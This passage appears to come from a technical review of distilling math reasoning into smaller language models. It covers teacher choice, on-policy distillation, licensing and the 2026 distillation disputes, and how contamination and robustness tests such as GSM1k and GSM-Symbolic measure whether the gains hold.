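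MetaMath-70B scored 82.3% on GSM8K, while GPT-3.5-Turbo, which wrote its training data, scored 80.8%. The difference is about 20 problems out of 1,319, and each score has a standard error of about one point, so the student may only have matched its teacher. Even that would be surprising if the student were just a copy. On MATH, it scored well below its teacher, at 26.6% against 34.1%.

Answer filtering explains how it can happen. The student never sees most of the teacher's failures, so it is copying a better version of the teacher. Suppose the teacher has two ways of approaching a type of problem and uses them equally often. One works 90% of the time and the other 30%, so the teacher's accuracy is 60%. Among the solutions that pass the filter, the good method now accounts for

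0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 75%

A student that copies this mixture, and carries out each method as well as the teacher does, will solve

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 75%

of new problems. It passes the teacher by 15 points without learning any method that the teacher lacked. The extra information comes from the answer key, which in MetaMath's case people had written.

A majority vote can filter solutions in a similar way without an answer key. Toshniwal and colleagues sampled 32 solutions to each of their invented problems and kept those that agreed with the most common answer. A student that learns to give the teacher's majority answer in a single attempt will beat the teacher's single attempts, as long as the majority is usually right. Neither kind of filter helps with problems the teacher never solves.

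The results also depend on what the student model already knows. LLaMA-2-70B scored 56.8% on GSM8K before training on MetaMathQA, while the 7B student reached only 66.5% after training on the same data. So training on filtered data from GPT-3.5-Turbo was not enough by itself for a student to match GPT-3.5-Turbo.

Some claims that students have beaten GPT-4 are based on comparisons with a weaker version than the one that taught them. Li and colleagues' 70B student scored 52.8% on MATH, just above the 52.6% of a GPT-4 version from March 2023, but its teacher, the later GPT-4 Turbo, scored 64.5%. Zeng and colleagues' best student scored 51.2%, above the 42.5% that OpenAI first reported for GPT-4, but the version that wrote its training data scored 57.0% in their comparison.

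DeepSeek's students also scored below their teacher, R1. The 32B student was seven points behind it on AIME 2024. Another team, Skywork, trained that student further with reinforcement learning and raised its score to 79.7%, about level with R1's 79.8%. In this stage the student learned from its own attempts, so it no longer depended on R1 having solved a problem first.

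## Is the strongest teacher the best one, and may it be used?

The strongest teacher is often not the best one for a student model with three billion parameters or fewer. In tests with a few thousand training examples, such students learned more from short solutions than from a reasoning model's long traces. The companies behind the strongest closed models also forbid customers from using the output to train competing models. In 2026, US laboratories accused several Chinese developers of doing this on a large scale.

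### Small students and long traces

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, fine-tuned ten students on solutions to the MATH training problems. First they compared long traces from QwQ-32B-Preview with short solutions from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a teacher of the same size. Then they compared solutions from a large teacher, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, with those from a small one, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. In each comparison they kept only problems that both teachers had solved. These are the students' average scores on GSM8K, MATH, AMC 2023, AIME 2024 and OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems:

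| Student | Long traces | Short solutions | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8% | 19.5% | 16.9% | 20.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0% | 34.2% | 32.2% | 33.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3% | 43.4% | 39.7% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9% | 47.2% | 48.9% | 42.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.2% | 54.3% | 52.9% | 49.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0% | 59.3% | 59.5% | 53.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.8% | 19.5% | 16.5% | 18.5% |
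| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.5% | 33.1% | 32.8% | 31.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.2% | 31.5% | 25.6% | 25.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.2% | 54.3% | 57.6% | 53.3% |

Every student up to 3B did better with short solutions, and every larger student did better with long traces. The size of the teacher mattered less for small students. Only the three smallest did better with the 3B teacher than with the 72B one, and one of those gaps is under a point. For Qwen2.5-3B, the small teacher was the same model as the student, and training on the 72B model's solutions raised its score only 0.3 points more than training on its own correct ones.

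A few answers can noticeably change some of these gaps, because each student made only one attempt per problem and the 30 AIME problems count as much in the average as all of GSM8K. Qwen2.5-3B solved two more AIME problems after training on short solutions than after training on long traces, and those two problems account for 1.3 points of the 3.1-point gap between its two averages. The consistent pattern across ten students is better evidence than any single student's result.

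Small students trained on long traces seem to learn to write long answers without learning to control them. Qwen2.5-3B's answers averaged 3,385 tokens after training on long traces and 576 after training on short solutions. In one example, the student trained on long traces kept repeating itself and never stopped. When Li, Yue and colleagues mixed one part long traces with four parts short solutions, the student's answers averaged 1,249 tokens and its score rose to 45.9%, higher than with either kind of data alone. Mixing solutions from the 72B and 3B teachers in the same ratio gave 45.8%. The gains for Llama-3.2-3B were smaller, at about two points. The one-to-four ratio was the best of those the researchers tried on the same five tests, which slightly inflates the mixtures' scores.

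A small student probably needs either more examples or more prior mathematics before long traces are worth using. DeepSeek's 1.5B student, trained on about 800,000 samples from R1, scores 83.9% on MATH and 28.9% on AIME 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Its training set was more than a hundred times as large as the one Li, Yue and colleagues used, and DeepSeek started from a model specialized in mathematics. Li, Yue and colleagues also found that a specialized 1.5B model had much less trouble with long traces than a general one.

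Other things matter in a teacher besides its size and the length of its traces. Qwen2.5-3B scored 33.5% with DeepSeek's 32B student as its teacher and 40.3% with QwQ-32B-Preview, which also writes long traces. Guha and colleagues likewise got better students from QwQ-32B than from R1. The researcher Nathan Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that the teams behind OpenThoughts and Olmo, another open project, have struggled to make the strongest models work as teachers, and that the best teacher is often "a smaller, surprising model".

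### Why a correct solution can be hard to learn from

Three papers from 2026 look for the cause in the solutions themselves. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether a student can use a correct solution. They gave the student the first 25%, 50% or 75% of the solution and had it write the rest, with four attempts from each starting point. The solution's prefix recovery is the share of all twelve attempts that end in the right answer. A student that fails even when given 75% of the solution probably can't carry out the last steps.

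On the same 1,000 solutions, average recovery was 71.0% for a student with 0.6 billion parameters, 85.5% for one with 1.7 billion and 91.9% for one with 4 billion. Most of the improvement came from a group of solutions that the smallest student often failed to continue. Recovery on those was 48.0% for the smallest student and 84.8% for the largest. On the remaining solutions, it rose only from 94.0% to 99.1%.

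Prefix recovery does not fully separate a poorly matched solution from a weak student. A 0.6B model may fail to finish a solution because the approach doesn't suit it, or because it can't do the problem by any approach. Comparing several correct solutions to the same problem would help tell these apart. The grouping also uses the smallest student's results, so some of the narrowing would occur by chance. Still, the measure is useful because a developer can compute it before training and see which solutions a student is likely to struggle with.

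A stronger teacher may also not be better at every step. In *Validity-Calibrated Reasoning Distillation*, Saadi and Wang (2026) had a 1.5B student and its 7B teacher each propose the next token at many points in a solution. A separate model, trained to judge reasoning steps, scored both proposals from 0 to 1. The student's proposal scored at least as high as the teacher's at 28.8% of the points. Because this figure includes ties and the judge was no larger than the student, the figure is a rough estimate of how often the student's proposal was better.

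Saadi and Wang used the scores to decide how strongly to train on each token. They multiplied the normal update by the student's score divided by the teacher's. If the student's proposal scores 0.4 and the teacher's 0.8, the update is half as strong, and if they score 0.9 and 0.6, it is one and a half times as strong. The student therefore trains hardest where it is already doing well, on the reasoning that it can absorb a small correction at a step it can nearly do but gains little from a step far beyond it.

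With Qwen2-Math models, the 1.5B student averaged 23.7% over eight tests before training, 49.5% after ordinary distillation and 56.1% with the new method. The best earlier method reached 54.5%, and the 7B teacher scored 68.9%. Results got gradually worse when Saadi and Wang corrupted the ordering of the scores, so the judge seems to provide some useful information.

The third possible cause is the wrong turns in a long trace. R1 and similar models often start on an approach, abandon it and try another. Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories*, call the abandoned parts failed steps. They trained three students on 10,000 R1 traces with failed steps and, separately, on 10,000 without. The students generally scored higher, and wrote shorter answers, after training on the traces without failed steps. The two sets may also differ in difficulty, since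 R1 presumably takes fewer wrong turns on easy problems.

Discarding every trace with a failed step would waste a lot of data, so Luo and colleagues trained another model to rewrite those traces. They rewarded it when the student could easily predict the new text and when that text led the student towards the same answer as the original trace. It got no reward if a checking model still found a failed step. They report that students trained on the resulting data did better than those trained on R1's raw traces, on mathematics and other kinds of problem.

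This result is in tension with the idea that long traces help by showing a student how to recover from mistakes, because a trace without wrong turns contains no recoveries. Perhaps a student needs only a few examples of backtracking. In the mixed-data experiment, only a fifth of the solutions were long traces, and the student still learned to stop and try an alternative.

### On-policy distillation

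Rewriting the teacher's text still leaves the student training on someone else's solutions. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the solution and the teacher scores it token by token. The teacher reads the student's text and, at each position, assigns its own probabilities to every possible next token. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. For a solution y written by the student to a problem x, a common loss is

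loss = Σₜ Σᵥ p(v | x, y₍<t₎) log [ p(v | x, y₍<t₎) / q(v | x, y₍<t₎) ]

where p is the student's probability, q is the teacher's, t runs over the positions in the solution, v runs over the vocabulary, and y₍<t₎ is the text before position t. The inner sum is called the reverse KL divergence, and it is zero when student and teacher agree exactly.

Suppose a student has to halve 48. After writing "48", it gives a multiplication sign a probability of 0.6 and a division sign 0.4, while the teacher gives them 0.1 and 0.9. This position adds

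0.6 × log(0.6/0.1) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.9) ≈ 0.75

to the loss. At the next position both models are almost certain that the divisor is 2, which adds almost nothing. The training signal is therefore concentrated on the choice of operation, where the student is likely to go wrong. Checking only the final answer would give a single verdict on the whole solution.

This addresses the mismatch because the student trains on text of a length and style it can already produce, and it gets corrections to its own mistakes, which the teacher's text may never contain. But if the student's attempt goes badly wrong, the teacher has to continue from text it would never have written, and its corrections may be less useful.

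The experiments so far do not cleanly isolate the benefit of student-written text. Saadi and Wang's method and the strongest earlier method in their comparison both train on teacher-written and student-written solutions, and both beat ordinary distillation by several points. But they also use different loss functions from ordinary distillation, so the student-written text may not account for the whole gain.

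Li, Guo and colleagues tested the reverse KL loss on recorded solutions instead of solutions the student generated. Each student learned from the next larger Qwen3 model. On 581 olympiad problems, the 0.6B student gained 4.3 points and the 1.7B student gained 2.6, while the 4B student gained nothing and the 8B student lost one point. Some of the benefit for small students may therefore come from training on the teacher's full probabilities, regardless of who wrote the solutions.

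On-policy distillation also requires access to the teacher's token probabilities and a vocabulary shared by teacher and student, as Luo and colleagues point out. Closed models do not normally provide full probabilities, so this method favors open teachers or a company's own models. Lambert writes that developers increasingly use a version with several teachers in the later stages of training.

### OpenMathInstruct-1 and the case for an open teacher

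In early 2024, Toshniwal and colleagues showed that a weaker open model could replace GPT-4 as the teacher if it made enough attempts. For their OpenMathInstruct-1 dataset, Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B wrote 1.8 million correct solutions to the GSM8K and MATH training problems. Most of the solutions combined prose with Python programs.

Hard problems were the main obstacle for Mixtral. Given 224 attempts at each MATH training problem, it solved 80.1% of them at least once, while GPT-4 had solved 83.1% for ToRA in at most eleven attempts each. Using separate prompts for each branch of mathematics did not change Mixtral's figure. Toshniwal and colleagues also tried putting the human solutions that come with MATH in the prompt, but Mixtral often copied the answer, sometimes in a program that only printed it.

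They solved this by replacing the results of calculations with letters. In one problem, Lynne buys 7 books about cats and 2 about the solar system at $7 each. The altered solution says that she bought 7 + 2 = M books, which cost M × 7 = N dollars. This gave Mixtral the method but left it to do the calculations. Coverage of MATH rose to 85.9%, and all the prompts together, with 896 attempts per problem, reached 93.0%.

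They trained students on about a million of these solutions, half for GSM8K and half for MATH. For GSM8K they balanced the selection across problems, and for MATH they dropped the prose-only solutions to any problem that also had a solution with code. The best student scored 84.6% on GSM8K and 50.7% on MATH. ToRA is the best comparison, because its students also ran Python and its original solutions came from GPT-4:

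| Base model | Training data | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | OpenMathInstruct-1 | 75.9% | 43.6% |
| CodeLlama-7B | ToRA | 72.6% | 44.6% |
| CodeLlama-34B | OpenMathInstruct-1 | 80.7% | 48.3% |
| CodeLlama-34B | ToRA | 80.7% | 51.0% |
| Llama-2-70B | OpenMathInstruct-1 | 84.7% | 46.3% |
| Llama-2-70B | ToRA | 84.3% | 49.7% |
| CodeLlama-70B | OpenMathInstruct-1 | 84.6% | 50.7% |

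Models trained on OpenMathInstruct-1, whose solutions Mixtral wrote, matched or beat ToRA on GSM8K when they started from the same base model, and trailed it by one to three and a half points on MATH. The best OpenMathInstruct-1 model beat ToRA's 70B model on MATH, partly because it started from a different base model. With voting over 50 attempts, the OpenMathInstruct-1 models did slightly better than ToRA's on MATH at all three sizes compared. Toshniwal and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of solutions in OpenMathInstruct-1.

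The open teacher needed far more solutions to get this close. ToRA started with 16,000 from GPT-4 and later added attempts by its own student models. But Toshniwal and colleagues avoided GPT-4 because its output usually cost more, its behavior could change over time and make the work impossible to repeat, and OpenAI's terms restricted what anyone could do with the resulting models.

### Terms, licences and hidden reasoning

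Companies that sell access to closed models have long barred customers from using the output to build competing models. This also affects datasets. Toshniwal and colleagues mark all five GPT-made datasets they list, including MetaMathQA and MathInstruct, as lacking a permissive licence. They were able to release OpenMathInstruct-1 for commercial use because Mixtral's licence allowed it.

The reach of such restrictions is less clear. A contract normally binds the customer who accepted it, and a developer who downloads a published dataset may never have accepted it. Enforcement has also been light. In the February 2026 Interconnects article *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert recalls that academics and open developers in the US worried a lot about these terms until 2024, and adds that no company had taken action against any smaller model builder.

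Open teachers have licences too, and some impose conditions. In *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) sorts these licences into two groups. Models from DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen models and OpenAI's gpt-oss generally have standard permissive licences, which let anyone use, change and sell the model. Other models have custom terms. Meta's Llama 4 licence requires developers to put "Llama" in the names of models derived from it, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 licence requires companies that sell access to the model and earn more than $20 million to sign a separate agreement. Courts have tested few of these terms.

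*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, counts distillation as authorized if it takes place within one company or if the teacher is an open model with a permissive licence. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, describes an odd result of this distinction. Thinking Machines, a US laboratory, used solutions and other data from Moonshot's open Kimi K2.5 to start fine-tuning its Inkling model. It could do so legally, but the terms for GPT and Claude would not have allowed the same use of their output.

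Closed models also provide less useful text than they once did. GPT-4's short solutions were complete, so a student model could train on everything GPT-4 wrote. Many US developers now hide the long traces of their reasoning models. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, says they do this partly to keep competitors from training on the traces. Lambert notes in Interconnects that Google's Gemini once showed its reasoning and then stopped. The s1 project had used Gemini's traces while they were visible.

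A student model trained on a closed reasoning model's output may get only the finished answers, without the attempts and corrections that led to them. Open models such as R1 and gpt-oss show their full reasoning, which helps explain why they generated so much of the recent training data for mathematics.

### The disputes of 2026

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using its Claude models to train their own. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributes over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI also told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from US models for distillation, as Just Security reports.

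Anthropic notes that laboratories routinely distill their own models, and it does not object to distillation itself. It complains that the three companies broke its terms and its ban on use in China, and gained abilities in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost of developing them. It also argues that the resulting models are unlikely to keep safeguards against uses such as making biological weapons, and claims that the practice weakens US controls on chip exports by letting companies with fewer chips catch up.

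The US government took up the complaint. CNAS reports that on April 22 a House committee unanimously approved a bill against "model extraction attacks", and that a White House memorandum the next day described "industrial-scale campaigns" based mainly in China. In July, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling US models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, to make Kimi K3.

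A Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, answered that Fable 5 came out on July 1 and Kimi K3 on July 15, which would have left only 15 days to train a new model. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also quotes experts who called the accusations "political" and "reckless". They pointed to the lack of published evidence and argued that training on a model's output is not theft of intellectual property, because nobody holds copyright in that output.

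The reply about timing is a good answer to the claim about Fable 5, and Lambert agrees that Fable 5 probably had no effect on Kimi K3. But it doesn't answer Anthropic's earlier accusation about older Claude models. The copyright argument is also limited, because breaking a contract or opening accounts under false pretenses can be unlawful even if the output has no copyright.

Other critics see a double standard. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, a June essay by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, disputes that Chinese laboratories are doing something fundamentally different from Western ones. A memo from Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, argues that the US takes its position because it wants access to advanced AI, and competition around it, to stay aligned with American interests.

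In July, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*). By September 30, OpenAI was accusing Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* names both Moonshot and DeepSeek as users of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released earlier in September.

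### How much does the disputed data contribute?

Nobody has directly measured how much the disputed data improves Chinese models. As CNAS explains, a proper test would train the same model twice, with and without the data. Outsiders have neither the starting model nor the data, and the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. CNAS argues that well-run companies would not go to the trouble of getting the data if it didn't help. That is reasonable, but the data could be worth getting even if the companies don't depend on it.

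In Interconnects, Lambert estimates that the exchanges total 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each, with nearly all of the text going to MiniMax and Moonshot. By comparison, the Olmo 3 project used about 20 billion tokens for SFT. Lambert concludes that this much data could meaningfully improve a model, but that benefiting from it takes research, since output from some teachers unexpectedly makes a student worse.

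He expects DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have had a negligible effect, but that does not follow from the number alone. By his own assumption, they would contain 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens, and Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion were enough to distill R1 into smaller models. LIMO's student gained 41 points on AIME from 817 examples. A better reason to expect a small effect is that DeepSeek already had a strong reasoning model and could train it with reinforcement learning.

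Epoch AI tried to express the benefit as a saving in computing power. On MATH, students of R1 matched models that had used orders of magnitude more computing power in pre-training. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, the saving was only several-fold. Considering other evidence as well, Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation reduces the computing power needed several-fold across a broad range of abilities, which is probably not enough to make up for a tenfold disadvantage.

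The difference between the two tests also appears in small students. DeepSeek's 32B student scores 94.3% on MATH and 62.1% on GPQA, while its 1.5B student scores 83.9% and 33.8%. GPQA questions have four options, so the smaller student does only a little better than guessing. Competition mathematics evidently fits into a small model more easily than broad scientific knowledge does, so mathematics tests will overstate how well distillation works in general.

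Sources also disagree about the final quality of distilled models. The White House memorandum stated that they "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this is no longer always true, and cites the cybersecurity abilities of the Chinese model GLM 5.1. Student models sometimes outperform their teachers, so a strong result doesn't rule out distillation.

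Distillation probably contributes a smaller share of a leading model's ability than it did in 2024. Lambert argues that it is most useful for getting started in a new area, and that developers then rely on large amounts of reinforcement learning. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) likewise describes data from the strongest models as a good starting point for reasoning, but not the main driver of Chinese progress.

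Access to the strongest closed models matters less for mathematics than for coding. Anthropic's accusations against MiniMax and Moonshot mostly concern coding and tool use, and Anthropic lists general reasoning only in DeepSeek's case. DASD-4B-Thinking reached its high AIME scores with an open teacher.

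## Do the gains hold on problems the student has not seen?

Most of the gain on grade-school problems carries over to new problems of the same kind. Four students that had improved greatly on GSM8K kept 83% to 95% of the gain on a new test that people wrote later. Much less of the gain remains when a problem contains an irrelevant fact. Students trained on long reasoning traces scored lower on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, though their gains remained large.

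### Copies, paraphrases and problems of the same type

Orca-Math, MetaMathQA and similar datasets contain rewritten problems from the training sets of GSM8K and MATH, and the students trained on them were tested on the test sets of the same benchmarks. This is legitimate because the training and test problems are different, but both halves of GSM8K come from the same project and share a style. A student trained on hundreds of thousands of variations of the training problems is therefore unusually well prepared for the test set, and its score may overstate how well it solves word problems in general.

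In one GSM8K problem, James buys five packs of beef, at four pounds a pack and $5.50 a pound. Training data is contaminated if it contains this problem word for word, or a close paraphrase that asks what five four-pound packs cost him at $5.50 a pound. In either case, the student can answer from memory. If the data contains only a problem of the same type, such as one in which Maria buys six three-kilo bags of rice at $2 a kilo, the student has to do a new calculation, though it can still reuse a memorized pattern and multiply the three numbers.

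### What Orca-Math's check could find

Mitra and colleagues used no test problems as seeds for Orca-Math, but they looked for overlap anyway. They removed capitals, punctuation and common words from every question, then found the ten training questions most similar to each test question. For each pair they computed the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of words that two questions share divided by the number of different words in both together:

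J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Eight test questions had a similarity above 0.5 with a training question. Seven did when the team searched only the seed problems, so most of the overlap probably came from existing public datasets. When the team compared runs of two or more words instead of single words, no test question exceeded the threshold.

Even if the student solved all eight leaked questions purely from memory, its GSM8K score of 87% would be only 0.6 points too high, because those questions make up 0.6% of the test set.

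The zero for longer runs is less reassuring than it seems, because a check that compares pairs of words misses more near-copies. Suppose a test question has twelve different words after the clean-up, and a training question replaces two of them that are neither adjacent nor at either end. The questions share 10 of 14 words, a similarity of 0.71, so the single-word check catches the near-copy. But each changed word breaks two pairs, which leaves 7 shared pairs out of 15, a similarity of 0.47, so the pair check misses it.

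A thorough paraphrase can pass the single-word check too. Two questions of equal length must share more than two thirds of their words to reach the threshold, so new names and a few synonyms can keep a paraphrase below it. The check also covers only the Orca-Math data, so it can't detect test problems that Mistral-7B or GPT-4-Turbo saw in pre-training.

Mitra and colleagues also tested Orca-Math on six other sets of word problems, where it scored between 91% and 99%. These scores are weak evidence that the model can solve unfamiliar problems, because the training portions of all six sets had supplied seed problems for its training data.

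### New problems in GSM8K's style

A new test avoids most of these difficulties. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a set of 1,205 problems that people wrote in the style of GSM8K. The writers saw three GSM8K problems as examples and were not allowed to use a language model. A second person then solved each problem, and the team discarded it if the two answers disagreed, which left 1,419 of the original 2,108 problems. The team later dropped others so that the answers would be similar in magnitude to GSM8K's.

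GSM1k seems to be no harder than GSM8K. People solved an average of 4.36 GSM1k problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.07 GSM8K problems. Others tried to spot the one GSM1k problem in a group of five and succeeded 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. A model that does clearly worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K has therefore probably adapted to GSM8K in particular.

The results include three Xwin-Math students and a Mistral student called Math-Shepherd, which had reinforcement learning with a model that scores each step. The last column is the student's gain over its base model on GSM1k, as a share of its gain on GSM8K:

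| Base model and student | GSM8K, before and after | GSM1k, before and after | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, Xwin-Math | 14.1%, 55.2% | 11.6%, 49.2% | 91% |
| Llama-2-13B, Xwin-Math | 23.6%, 66.0% | 24.6%, 59.6% | 83% |
| Llama-2-70B, Xwin-Math | 55.2%, 80.6% | 54.4%, 77.2% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B, Math-Shepherd | 39.1%, 82.6% | 36.4%, 75.4% | 90% |

Li, Wang and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo as the teacher for Xwin-Math. The 7B student here scores far below the 82.6% in their paper, so it is probably an earlier version trained on less data, and perhaps with a different teacher.

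The gaps of six or seven points for the smaller students are about three times the standard error or more, so chance is unlikely to explain them. But the gaps depend partly on the prompt. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with worked examples from outside GSM8K and a different phrase before the answer, the gap shrank from 3.4 points to 0.5 for the 70B Xwin-Math student and from 6.0 to 3.3 for the 7B student. Math-Shepherd's gap stayed above seven points. With this prompt, the four students kept between 84% and 95% of their gains.

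Untuned models also score lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. For Llama-3-8B, the drop was 5.4 points with the first prompt and 1.3 with the second. The mathematics model DeepSeekMath-7B-RL scored 18.7% on GSM8K with the first prompt and 76.0% with the second, probably because the grader rejected correct answers in the wrong format. A difference of a few points between two tests can easily come from the prompt or the answer format.

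Leaked test problems alone are an unlikely explanation for the larger gaps. If a student's real accuracy is a, and it always solves the leaked share c of the test, its score will be

a + c(1 − a)

Math-Shepherd scored 75.4% on the new problems and 82.6% on GSM8K. For leaks alone to explain the difference, its training data would need to have included 29% of the GSM8K test set. It also assigned a relatively low probability to the text of the test problems, which is unexpected for a model that had memorized them. Across all models, those that assigned the test text a higher probability tended to have larger gaps between the two scores, but the correlation was only 0.36. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers collected training data similar to GSM8K, or released whichever version of a model scored best on it, either of which would raise the score without leaking test problems.

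### Changed numbers and irrelevant facts

Altering old problems takes less work than writing new ones. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K test problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 versions of the 100-problem test. They also made harder versions by adding one or two clauses, such as a discount on a phone bill above $10.

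Another set, GSM-NoOp, adds an irrelevant fact to each problem. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but Llama-3-8B and OpenAI's o1-mini both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

The nearest thing to a student in these results is Mathstral-7B, a mathematics version of Mistral 7B, though its training data may not have come from a stronger model:

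| Test | Mistral-7B v0.3 | Mathstral-7B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 original problems | 44.0% | 80.0% | 36.0 |
| New names and numbers | 40.0% | 74.0% | 34.0 |
| One extra clause | 15.6% | 57.4% | 41.8 |
| Two extra clauses | 3.9% | 35.5% | 31.6 |
| An irrelevant fact | 16.7% | 20.4% | 3.7 |

When the names and numbers changed, Mathstral lost six points and the general model lost four, so Mathstral kept almost all of its advantage. Its advantage was also large on the longer problems. Adding irrelevant facts removed about nine tenths of the advantage.

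Stronger models had the same weakness in 2024. GPT-4o scored 95% on the original problems and 63% on GSM-NoOp, while o1-preview scored 96% and 77%. Ordinary GSM8K problems rarely include irrelevant numbers, so a model trained on thousands of them may learn to use every number it finds. Some of the added facts can also confuse people. One problem asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, and a careful reader might wonder whether to leave out the donated ones.

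The smaller drops on changed numbers are hard to tell from noise. Mathstral's scores on the 50 generated tests had a standard deviation of 3.5 points, and its score on the original problems was 1.7 standard deviations above their average, which is unusual but not extraordinary. Mirzadeh and colleagues found significant drops for most models with one statistical test, but acknowledge that the drops are not significant under another test their critics prefer.

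Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original problems than they averaged on the generated ones. All the models took the same 100 original problems, so slightly easier numbers in those problems could have helped nearly all of them. The generated problems do have somewhat more three-digit answers, but the two models tested on arithmetic could add numbers of that size almost perfectly, so the size of the numbers probably explains only a little of the gap.

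Mirzadeh and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-3.5 on 10,000 problems with one extra clause. The model improved slightly on other problems with one extra clause but got worse on harder problems with two. However, all 10,000 training problems came from 50 templates, so they had very little variety.

### Linked problems and misleading methods

In *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*, Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) joined GSM8K test problems in pairs, so that the answer to the first became a number in the second. In one pair, the first problem asks how many female unicorns live in the Scottish Highlands, given that a third of the world's 27 unicorns live there and two thirds of those are female. The answer, 6, becomes X in the second problem. That problem asks for the size of Timothy's locker, given that Peter's is X cubic inches and a quarter as big as Zack's, which is half as big as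 Timothy's. With X = 6, the answer is 48 cubic inches.

If a model solves the first problems with accuracy S₁ and the second ones with accuracy S₂, it should solve the pairs with accuracy

S₁ × S₂

A model that solves 90% of the first problems and 90% of the second problems should solve 81% of the pairs. Most models fell short of this, small models by much more than large ones.

Mathematics training did not close the gap. NuminaMath-7B, a student trained on the NuminaMath data, fell short by about as much as general models of its size. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct solved more than 80% of the competition problems in MATH but less than 60% of the grade-school pairs. By the formula, a model that solves only 77% of the single problems should score 60% on the pairs.

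Longer fine-tuning made this worse. Hosseini and colleagues trained Gemma-2-27B on GSM8K's human solutions and, separately, on its own correct solutions to the same problems. For the first 100 training steps, its accuracy rose on single problems and on pairs of problems. By 400 steps, it had risen further on single problems but fallen on pairs. The machine-written solutions generally gave better results on both tests, so they did not cause the decline.

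Leaked test problems do not explain the shortfall either. When given problems one at a time, most models did about as well on the second problems with a changed number as on the originals. When given pairs, they tended to miss words like "each" or "per month" in the first problem, and to make small mistakes in the second even after solving the first correctly. An unrelated first problem did little harm, so the difficulty came mostly from having to use the first answer in the second problem.

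*MATH-Perturb* (2025) tests for a different shortcut, in which a model recognizes a type of problem and applies the usual method without checking that it fits. It takes problems from MATH's hardest level (*Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness*, 2025) and creates two versions of them. In the simple version, the change is small and the original method still works. The hard version also changes the wording only a little, but the original method no longer works.

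A made-up example shows the difference between a simple change to a problem and a hard one. The smallest value of x² − 6x + 11 is 2, since the expression equals (x − 3)² + 2. Changing the 11 to 14 is a simple change, because the same method gives the new answer, 5. Limiting x to values between 4 and 10 is a hard change, because the same method still gives 2, at x = 3, which is now outside the range. The right answer is 3, at x = 4.

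The hard problems also require more skill, so a lower score on them does not by itself prove that a model has memorized methods. An answer that the old method would have produced is stronger evidence of memorization.

### Backward questions and a change of benchmark

Yu and colleagues tested whether students could reverse a calculation. They made 1,270 backward questions from GSM8K's test set, each giving the answer to a problem and asking for one of its numbers. For example, the forward calculation in one problem about beef is 5 × 4 × 5.50 = 110. The backward question replaces the 5 with x, so the student must solve 22x = 110. Students trained on human GSM8K solutions, on the RFT dataset or on WizardMath's data did much worse on the backward questions than on the ordinary ones. The MetaMath student did far better than these students on the backward questions.

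MetaMath's success on this test is not surprising, because the student had practised this exact format. The backward questions in MetaMathQA were made by the same two methods and use the same stock phrase about an "unknown variable x". The other students' results are more informative, because those students had learned to solve problems in one direction and often could not solve the same problems in the other. However, backward questions also need some algebra and may be harder for that reason.

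A fairer test of MetaMath is to train a student on the data for one benchmark and test it on the other. Yu and colleagues did this with LLaMA-2-7B:

| Training data | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.6% | 2.5% |
| Human solutions to MATH | 13.8% | 4.7% |
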